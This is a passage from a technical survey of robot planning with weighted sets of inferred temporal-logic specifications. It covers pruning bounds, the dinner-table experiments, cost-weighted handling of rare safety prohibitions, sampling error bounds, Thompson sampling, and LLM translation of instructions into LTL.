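Let V_K(π) be the part of the expected satisfaction that comes from the kept candidates. The full value V(π) also includes wᵢPᵢ(π) for each dropped candidate. Each of these terms lies between 0 and wᵢ, so for every policy π

0 ≤ V(π) − V_K(π) ≤ ε

Now let π* be the best policy for the full set and π_K the best policy for the kept candidates. Then

V(π*) ≤ V_K(π*) + ε ≤ V_K(π_K) + ε ≤ V(π_K) + ε

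The first and last steps use the inequality above. The middle step holds because no policy has a higher V_K than π_K. Planning for the kept candidates therefore loses at most ε of expected satisfaction. On the ±1 scale, where the value is 2V(π) − 1, the loss is at most 2ε. If the planner finds an approximate solution whose V_K is 0.02 below the best, the total loss is at most ε + 0.02.

δ therefore limits how much pruning can increase the probability of failure. An earlier section showed that it doesn't limit the total probability of failure. In that section's example with incompatible goals, the policy for δ = 0.1 fails with probability 0.2. The best policy for the full set fails just as often, so pruning doesn't increase the probability of failure there.

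Dividing the kept weights by 1 − ε makes them sum to one again. If the reward depends only on these weights, this doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's value by the same number. It can change the best policy if the reward includes something else, such as a time penalty. If the kept weights add up to 0.75, for example, renormalizing them makes satisfaction a third more valuable relative to time. Renormalizing can also make a policy look better than it is, since a policy that satisfies all the kept candidates scores 1 even if it violates all the dropped ones.

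### When the loss reaches the bound

No smaller bound holds for every weighted set. Suppose a candidate with weight 0.9 requires the plate and the bowl in any order, and another with weight 0.1 also requires the plate to come first. Once the second is dropped, either order satisfies the remaining candidate, so the planner may choose the bowl first. The expected satisfaction is then 0.9 instead of 1, a loss of exactly ε.

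Better tie-breaking would help in this example, but not in general. Suppose starting with the bowl always works, while starting with the plate works with probability 0.999 and otherwise ruins the run. The planner then strictly prefers to start with the bowl and loses 0.999 − 0.9 = 0.099.

In many other cases, the loss is far below ε, and the planner can check this after it has found π_K. Since π* is no better than π_K on the kept candidates, any loss must come from the dropped ones. The loss is therefore at most

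the sum of wᵢ(1 − Pᵢ(π_K)) over the dropped candidates

The planner can estimate each Pᵢ(π_K) by simulation, again without a product automaton. If ε is 0.3 but the policy satisfies each dropped candidate in 99% of runs, the loss is at most about 0.003.

### The dinner-table experiment

Shah, Li and Shah tested pruning on their belief with 25 candidates. An earlier section compared the variety of the four policies in simulation. The table adds the size of each automaton and the results of 20 runs per policy on a real robot arm.

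| Criterion | Candidates kept | Automaton states | Robot runs with a violation | Simulated runs with a violation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The paper doesn't list the weights, but they can be bounded from the cutoffs. The four most likely candidates had a total weight of at least 0.9, so the other 21 shared at most 0.1. The top three had a total of at least 0.7 but less than 0.9, so keeping only those three gave an ε between 0.1 and 0.3. The most likely candidate had a weight below 0.7, so keeping only that one gave an ε above 0.3.

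Shah, Li and Shah describe the results as a trade-off between computation, variety (which they call creativity) and the risk of violating the specification, but the trade-off is very uneven. Going from 25 candidates to four removed 85% of the automaton's states and added only two violations, which could easily be chance. MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores* reports six mistakes in 20,000 simulated runs, whereas the paper's table lists three for the full set. Going from four candidates to three removed only 96 more states. Going from three to one removed another 160, but raised the violation rate from under 0.1% to about 50%.

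The savings in computation also mattered less than they appear to in the table. Pruning reduces the number of reachable combinations of automaton and table, counted as before, from at most 3,280 to at most 704, but a planner with a known model can solve either problem easily. Pruning would matter more for a set whose full product is too large to build, but then nobody could run the comparison in the first row.

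The robot runs add little to the simulations. Twenty runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14%. All 20 runs used different orders under every criterion, as expected with thousands of possible orders, so they don't show any difference in variety between the criteria.

Some of the violations probably come from the robot's softmax rule, which picks a worse-looking action more often when the difference in value is small. The published chance-constrained reward does not renormalize the weights, so dropping candidates shrinks these differences. At the evaluation temperature of 0.01, an action that looks worse by 0.1 is e^(−10) times as likely as the best one. If the kept weights add up to 0.75 and the difference shrinks to 0.075, this ratio becomes e^(−7.5), about 12 times as large. Renormalizing leaves the best policy unchanged, but it could have made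 the robot pick worse-looking actions less often.

The only test of pruning in this kind of planning seems to be from 2020, and it used one belief about one task. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah used the same planner in their follow-up study, but only with the minimum-regret criterion.

### Why three candidates were enough

The planner kept the true specification, which ranked fourth, with δ = 0.1 but dropped it with δ = 0.3. The policy produced with δ = 0.3 still violated the true specification in only 13 of 20,000 runs. The total probability of the dropped candidates cannot explain this low rate, because a policy that ignores a candidate could violate it every time.

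A better explanation is that any run that satisfies all three kept candidates also satisfies the true specification. *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* similarly attributes the low error rate of these policies to satisfying as many candidates as possible at once. For example, suppose one kept candidate requires the dinner plate before the small plate, and another requires the small plate before the bowl. A robot that satisfies both requirements will stack all three pieces correctly, even if no kept candidate states the whole order.

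This kind of implication is easy to check for candidates from the template of Shah, Kamath and colleagues. If every clause of a dropped candidate appears in at least one kept candidate, the kept candidates imply it. They can also imply it when one of its clauses appears in none of them, because ordering clauses can combine. For example, "dinner plate before small plate" and "small plate before bowl" together imply "dinner plate before bowl". For arbitrary formulas, the planner has to check whether any trace satisfies all the kept candidates and violates the dropped one, which can be as hard as building a product.

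The most likely candidate lacked one of the true ordering constraints and, given its 193 states, probably contained only one ordering clause. The policy succeeded in 9,920 of 20,000 runs, or 49.6%, which suggests that the clause was "small plate before bowl". With that clause, a robot that picks at random among the allowed pieces would put the dinner plate before the small plate half the time, and the whole stack would then be in order. With either of the other two true clauses, it would produce a correct stack only a quarter of the time.

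Judging by the automaton sizes, at least one of the three kept candidates probably also included a clause that the true specification lacks. Adding the true specification to the three increased the automaton from 353 states to 449. If the three had contained exactly the true clauses between them, their states would already have determined the state of the true specification, and the automaton would not have grown. Shah, Kamath and colleagues note that extra ordering clauses constrain a task too much but don't lead to incorrect behavior. Such clauses would also help explain why the policies with more candidates used fewer different orders.

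When the kept candidates together imply a dropped one, the policy is guaranteed to satisfy the dropped one only if it satisfies all the kept ones. Let η be the probability that π_K violates at least one kept candidate. If the kept candidates together imply every dropped one, then π_K satisfies each dropped candidate with probability at least 1 − η, and the bound from the simulation check becomes εη. In one case that Shah, Li and Shah discuss, the strictest candidate is also the most likely. If its weight is only 0.4, keeping only that candidate gives ε = 0.6, but dropping the others does no harm if the robot can always satisfy the one kept.

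Dropping a looser candidate can lower expected satisfaction when the strict candidate is risky to satisfy. Suppose the strict candidate has weight 0.6 and requires placing the plate and then the bowl, while the looser one has weight 0.4 and requires only the bowl. Any run that satisfies the strict candidate also satisfies the looser one. Placing the bowl alone always works, but placing the plate first works with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves both candidates unsatisfied. A planner that keeps both candidates places the bowl alone, for an expected satisfaction of 0.4. A planner that keeps only the strict candidate tries the plate first and achieves 0.1.

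Weight alone is not enough to decide which candidates to keep. When two candidates have similar weights, it can be better to keep the one that adds a clause missing from the rest.

### Rare but costly prohibitions

Expected satisfaction does not account for how harmful it would be to violate each candidate, so the ε bound can be misleading when an unlikely candidate forbids something dangerous.

Fushimi and colleagues give an instruction that raises this problem: "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." This could mean that the robot must avoid A only if it goes to C, or that it must avoid A in either case. Their program returns both readings as formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with explicit time limits, and gives each a score that can be converted into a probability.

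Suppose the first reading has probability 0.95 and the second 0.05, and people are working in A. With δ = 0.1, the planner drops the second reading and may send the robot straight through A. This lowers expected satisfaction by at most 0.05. But if violating the second reading would be 100 times as bad as an ordinary failure, the expected harm is equivalent to 0.05 × 100 = 5 ordinary failures.

To account for this, let cᵢ be the cost of violating candidate i if it is the true specification, which plays the same role as the earlier stakes uᵢ. The planner now minimizes the expected cost, which is the sum of wᵢcᵢ(1 − Pᵢ(π)) over all candidates. Leaving out candidate i removes a term between 0 and wᵢcᵢ. The same argument as before then shows that pruning raises the expected cost by at most

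the sum of wᵢcᵢ over the dropped candidates

The planner should therefore rank candidates by weight times cost instead of by weight alone. The following example uses invented numbers for a dinner table.

| Candidate | Weight | Cost of violation | Weight × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the plates in order | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Fork before spoon | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Glass last | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
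| Keep the hot dish away from the child | 0.03 | 50 | 1.50 |

Pruning by cumulative probability with δ = 0.1 keeps the first two candidates, and expected cost could increase by 0.05 + 1.50 = 1.55. Pruning by weight times cost keeps the first and last candidates, and expected cost could increase by only 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. The reward must also include the costs. If the planner kept the rule about the hot dish but gave it a reward of only 0.03, the stacking rule would override it in almost any conflict.

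The limit should apply to the total weight of all dropped candidates, not to each one separately. For example, a prohibition that is dangerous to violate may appear in 20 candidates with a weight of 0.005 each. Each candidate looks negligible, but together they make the prohibition 10% likely.

A single cost per candidate can also treat violations of different severity alike. In the instruction about A, B and C, a robot can violate the stricter reading by entering A or by arriving a second late, and only entering A is dangerous. A designer could assign separate costs to the deadline and the prohibition. The planner would then add wᵢ times the cost of each broken clause, and the bound would use the largest total cost that each dropped candidate could incur.

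MIT News describes choosing among the four criteria by how serious failure would be, with more caution for safety-critical tasks and more flexibility for others. This sets one level of caution for the whole task. Multiplying each rule's weight by how serious breaking it would be lets the planner ignore an unlikely rule about glasses but respect an equally unlikely rule about a hot dish.

Rough upper limits on the costs are enough for pruning. If nobody can give a limit for a prohibition, keeping it is the safe choice and may have little downside. In Fushimi and colleagues' example, the stricter reading implies the looser one, so a robot that can reach B in time without entering A satisfies both. They also suggest showing the user the paths each reading produces, so the user can rule out a wrong reading before the robot moves.

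### Restoring dropped candidates

A candidate that looks unlikely now may look likely after more evidence. But if a program drops a candidate by setting its weight to zero, later evidence cannot raise the weight, because each update multiplies the old weight.

For example, suppose a candidate with weight 0.05 has one more clause than the only other candidate, which has weight 0.95. Under the likelihood described earlier, five demonstrations that satisfy both formulas change the odds from 1:19 to 32:19, which gives the stricter candidate a weight of about 0.63. A program that deleted the stricter candidate at the start would still give the other a weight of 1.

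The remedy is to keep the full list of candidates and, after each update, prune a fresh copy of it for the compiled problem. A formula and its weight take almost no space compared with the product automaton. Rerunning the inference from the original prior, with all the demonstrations and answers so far, can also bring back a lost candidate, but takes more computation.

If a robot asks about doubtful runs, pruning can also keep it from collecting the evidence it needs. When all the kept candidates accept a run and only a dropped one rejects it, the pruned belief gives the run a 100% chance of acceptance, so the robot has no reason to ask about it. Using the full list of candidates to choose questions avoids this problem, but finding the most doubtful run may then require building the large product that pruning was meant to avoid.

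Roy and Huang describe a related problem in learning a single formula. Their learner compares its current hypothesis with rival formulas and queries a teacher about a trace on which the two disagree. If it checks only the K highest-ranked rivals in each round, it may stop because all of them are equivalent to its hypothesis, even though the correct formula is ranked lower. Comparing all rivals guarantees that it finds the correct formula, provided that formula is in the set it searches. In their experiments, the learner found all 36 target formulas, with an average of fewer than seven queries beyond the first ten labeled traces.

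## Sampling candidates from the posterior

Pruning starts from a list of candidates with known weights. For inferred formulas, that list already comes from random sampling, because the template allows too many formulas to enumerate. If the ordering clauses can form any forest of tree-shaped orders, eight table pieces have 9⁷ possible orders. There are also 2⁹ ways to choose the other clauses, which gives about 2.4 billion formulas in total. Twelve pieces would give more than 10¹⁶.

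The Markov chain of Shah, Kamath and colleagues takes a fixed number of samples regardless of the size of this space. On simulated navigation tasks, it took an average of 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. TempLogIn, an earlier program that must check all shorter formulas before longer ones, took 33 minutes for formulas with three clauses and had not finished after 24 hours for formulas with five.

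Because the candidates are sampled, their stored weights differ from the exact posterior probabilities. A planner may also sample a second time, drawing a few candidates from a long stored list to keep the product small. The sampling error from either step can lead to a worse plan.

### How sampled weights affect the plan

Let w₁, …, wₙ be the exact weights and ŵ₁, …, ŵₙ the sampled ones, with ŵᵢ = 0 for a candidate that the sample missed. The *total variation distance* between them is

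d = ½ (|w₁ − ŵ₁| + … + |wₙ − ŵₙ|)

It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of weights give to any group of candidates. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, 2020) uses both definitions.

Let V(π) be the expected satisfaction of policy π under the exact weights and V_S(π) its value under the sampled ones. Their difference is

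V(π) − V_S(π) = (w₁ − ŵ₁)P₁(π) + … + (wₙ − ŵₙ)Pₙ(π)

Each Pᵢ(π) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference is largest if the policy always satisfies the candidates whose weight the sample underestimates and never satisfies the others. The difference then equals the total underestimate. Because both sets of weights sum to one, the total underestimate equals the total overestimate, and each equals d, half the sum of the absolute differences. The same argument works in the other direction, so no policy's expected satisfaction changes by more than d.

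If π* is the best policy for the exact weights and π_S the best for the sampled ones, then

V(π*) ≤ V_S(π*) + d ≤ V_S(π_S) + d ≤ V(π_S) + 2d

Planning with the sample therefore loses at most 2d. For example, suppose two incompatible candidates have weights 0.55 and 0.45, but the sample gives each of them 0.5, so d is 0.05. The candidates tie in the sample, and if the planner picks the less likely one, it loses 0.1. If the sample omits some candidates but keeps the rest in the right proportions, d is the pruned mass, and the loss is at most d.

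### How many draws are enough

For one fixed policy, each draw of a candidate gives a number Pᵢ(π) between 0 and 1, and the average over all draws estimates V(π). By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent draws misses V(π) by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). Therefore ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738 draws are enough to keep the error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of candidates.

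This guarantee covers only a policy chosen before the draws. A planner chooses its policy because it scores well on the sample, which favors policies that happen to score higher on the sample than under the posterior. To be safe, the estimate has to be accurate for all policies at once, so d has to be small. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) uses total variation because it controls the errors in the averages of all functions with values between 0 and 1.

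With 25 candidates there are 2²⁵ possible groups. For each group, the sample underestimates the probability by 0.05 or more with probability at most e^(−2m × 0.05²). (Overestimating a group means underestimating the rest, so one direction is enough.) The chance that this happens for at least one group is at most the sum over all groups. Keeping the sum below 0.05 requires

m ≥ (25 ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 4,065

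Fewer draws are enough if the candidates are nested, because a run that satisfies one candidate also satisfies every looser one. This leaves only 24 groups of satisfied candidates to check, excluding the empty group and the full one.

| Guarantee with 95% confidence | Independent draws |
|---|---|
| One fixed policy, error at most 0.05 | 738 |
| All policies, 25 nested candidates, error at most 0.05 | 1,374 |
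| All policies, any 25 candidates, error at most 0.05 | 4,065 |
| All policies, any 25 candidates, error at most 0.025 | 16,260 |

The last row is the one that limits the planner's loss to 0.05, because the loss can be twice the error.

The calculation for 25 candidates assumes that the planner knew the list before drawing. A Markov chain discovers its candidates as it goes, and Cohen and colleagues explain that no fixed number of draws works for every distribution when the number of possible outcomes is unlimited. They prove a bound that depends only on the sample's own frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

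d ≤ (√ŵ₁ + √ŵ₂ + …) / √m + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

In the dinner-table belief with 25 candidates, the top four had a total weight of at least 0.9, so the square roots of the 25 weights add up to at most 3.35. With 10,000 independent draws, d would be at most 0.074 with 95% confidence. This bound includes the error from formulas that the sample missed.

### Draws from a Markov chain

The draws of a Markov chain are not independent, since each formula depends on the one before. When the chain rejects a proposal, it counts the current formula again. If draws k steps apart have correlation ρᵏ, m draws estimate an average about as precisely as m(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 526 independent draws, fewer than the 738 needed for a single fixed policy. With ρ = 0.99, they are equivalent to about 50.

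A chain can also fail to reach a group of likely formulas, for example because every path to them passes through formulas that most demonstrations violate. The weights may then look stable even though they are badly wrong. The usual precaution is to start several chains from different formulas and compare their results.

The program can avoid part of the sampling error by weighting each distinct formula by its score (prior times likelihood) instead of by how often the chain visited it. The ratio of two formulas' scores is the exact ratio of their weights, so the only remaining error comes from formulas the chain never visited. With two of the three priors that Shah, Kamath and colleagues tried, this takes extra work, because different random choices can produce the same formula and the program has to add up their probabilities.

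Shah, Li, and Shah planned with beliefs from such chains, as did Shah, Wadhwania, and Shah, but neither paper tests how much the plan would change with a different set of draws.

### Accuracy and the size of the product

Drawing the same formula twice changes its weight but adds no automaton, so 4,065 draws from 25 candidates still give a product of at most 25 automata. If the 25 weights are already available, sampling only adds noise. Each additional distinct formula can multiply the size of the product, which limits how many automata the planner can combine. Sampling from a stored list makes sense when the list is much longer than that limit.

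Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates and the planner draws 50. The sample leaves out at least 95% of the probability, so d is at least 0.95 and the guarantee for all policies is useless. The plan may still be good if the candidates share most of their clauses, but this depends on the candidates and not on the sampling.

Sampling can represent a requirement better than pruning if many unlikely candidates contain it. Suppose 50 candidates have a probability of 0.016 each, and 200 others, all of which forbid entering a certain room, have a probability of 0.001 each. Keeping only the 50 most likely candidates loses the prohibition, although its total probability is 0.2. About ten of 50 random draws would contain it, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 70,000.

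The planner can check the finished policy by simulation, as described earlier, however it picked its candidates. If the list is long, it can draw a new formula for each simulated run instead of checking every candidate. The share of successful runs estimates V(π). Because the policy was fixed before the test, 738 independent draws are enough for an error below 0.05.

### Satisfying a single drawn formula

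In the extreme case, the planner draws one formula at the start of each run, according to the weights, and tries to satisfy only that one. Suppose two incompatible candidates have weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the robot can always satisfy whichever one it chooses. It draws the first with probability 0.7 and is then right with probability 0.7. The same holds for the second with 0.3, so the expected satisfaction is

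0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

The best plan always follows the first candidate and achieves 0.7. Drawing several formulas and following the majority gets closer to this value with more draws, achieving 0.61 with three and 0.67 with 11.

The gap can be much larger for compatible candidates. In the earlier example, the three corners to visit had weights 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. A robot that samples one corner and visits only that corner achieves 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.35² ≈ 0.35, while a robot that visits all three achieves 1.

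In return, the planner needs only one small automaton at a time, and the behavior varies between runs. If the candidate with weight 0.3 in the incompatible pair is the true one, the best plan fails every evening until the weights change, while planning for a single draw each evening succeeds about three times out of ten.

This variety is more useful when someone gives feedback. In the earlier example, the candidate that only requires the bowl has weight 0.7, and the one that also requires the plate first has weight 0.3. The best plan satisfies both, so the robot learns nothing from the teacher's approval. If the robot instead follows a single drawn formula and does no more than it requires, it will place the bowl alone in 70% of runs and learn from the teacher's reaction whether the order matters. Until then, its expected satisfaction is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79 instead of 1. Drawing one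 hypothesis, acting on it and then updating the weights is called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933. The doubtful runs of Shah, Wadhwania and Shah collect information more deliberately, but they require the full product.

### Rare candidates

A candidate with posterior probability 0.02 has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of being absent from 50 independent draws. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 149 draws, or more if the draws are correlated. Missing the candidate matters most if it is a safety rule.

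*Importance sampling* draws such candidates more often than their weights imply and adjusts how much each draw counts. If the program draws candidate i with probability gᵢ instead of wᵢ, it counts each draw of that candidate wᵢ/gᵢ times, which keeps the estimate of V(π) correct on average. Suppose the program raises the rare candidate's probability from 0.02 to 0.2. Each draw of it then counts 0.1 times, each draw of another candidate counts 0.98/0.8 = 1.225 times, and the chance of missing the rare candidate in 50 draws falls to about 1 in 70,000. The estimate becomes less precise for the other candidates. Because a draw can now count up to 1.225 times, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,108 draws instead of 738 for a fixed policy.

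If violations differ in cost, it makes sense to draw candidates in proportion to weight times cost. In the previous section's hot-dish example, the rule about the dish had a weight of only 0.03 but would make up 61% of the draws, so five draws would miss it less than 1% of the time. A Markov chain can do something similar without a list of candidates. The program multiplies the score of every formula that contains a certain prohibition by, say, 10, and divides those formulas' weights by 10 at the end.

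The designer can also force the planner to include certain prohibitions. The planner adds each one with its exact weight and uses sampling only to divide the remaining probability. If the chain never visited a prohibition, the program can find its weight relative to any visited formula by comparing their scores. As with pruning, the reward has to include the penalty for a violation. These steps do not protect against a danger that nobody thought of and the template cannot express.

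### Formulas drawn from language models

A program can also prompt a language model many times to translate the same instruction into LTL, then weight each formula by its share of the answers. Several recent systems draw such samples, but use them to choose one formula.

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to paraphrase each command 20 times and a fine-tuned model to write 10 formulas for each paraphrase. It groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and keeps only the largest group, which amounts to the "most likely" criterion. Voting raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% for tabletop block-moving commands. The researchers had generated these commands from known formulas, so each had a single right answer and there was little reason to keep a second reading.

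Wu and colleagues argue that voting gives high confidence whenever the model is right more than half the time. The model has to be right that often on the particular command, not just on average. If it misreads a command the same way in 70% of its answers, more draws only make the wrong formula more certain to win. Any mistake in a paraphrase also affects all 10 formulas drawn from it, so the 200 draws contain less information than 200 independent ones. The large gain from voting suggests that most mistakes in these tests did not repeat the same misreading.

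*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has a model translate each instruction five times, then accepts one formula or declines to answer. Wang and colleagues chose this because a planner "executes one formula rather than weighing several". That is true of most planners, but the compiled problem weighs several formulas. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) consults a second model, and if necessary the user, when the first model is uncertain. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) includes a system for complex and ambiguous robot instructions that also generates one LTL formula for each.

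Wang and colleagues' results suggest that using the shares of answers directly as weights is risky. They gave GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, 20 examples and asked it to translate instructions into signal temporal logic. When its five answers disagreed, 77.8% of the translations were wrong, but when they agreed, 37.5% were still wrong. A weighted set built from five matching answers would give a single formula weight 1, although such formulas were correct only 62.5% of the time. For ordinary LTL, between 50% and 65% of translations were wrong, depending on the instructions' complexity, and agreement predicted correctness only slightly better than chance. These rates do not apply to all translators, since a model fine-tuned for the benchmark was wrong only about 2% of the time.

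Drawing more samples brings the sampled weights closer to the model's own distribution of answers, but the planner needs the probability that the user meant each formula. The total error is at most the distance from the sampled weights to the model's distribution plus the distance from that distribution to the correct probabilities, and more samples reduce only the first distance.

Some of the apparent errors may be real ambiguity. In the benchmark, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas. For these, a planner could keep both readings instead of choosing one, as with the scored readings of Fushimi and colleagues in the previous section. No one seems to have measured the expected satisfaction of a plan made for a weighted set of formulas from a language model. Such a set could also take a lot of computation to compile. The automata for the drone commands in *SELP* had 354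 states on average, so combining two unrelated ones could produce more than 125,000 states.

Observed behavior can correct the model's weights. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model proposes Python programs that predict what another agent will do. The method reweights the programs by how well they explain the agent's past actions, then runs the few most likely ones. The same idea would work for LTL if a person gave both an instruction and demonstrations. Suppose a model proposes one formula in 80% of its answers and a version with one extra clause in the other 20%. Under the likelihood of Shah, Kamath and colleagues, three demonstrations that satisfy both formulas would change the odds from 4:1 for the shorter one to 2:1 for the longer one. Demonstrations cannot raise the weight of a formula that the model never proposes, just as they cannot raise the weight of a deleted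 candidate.
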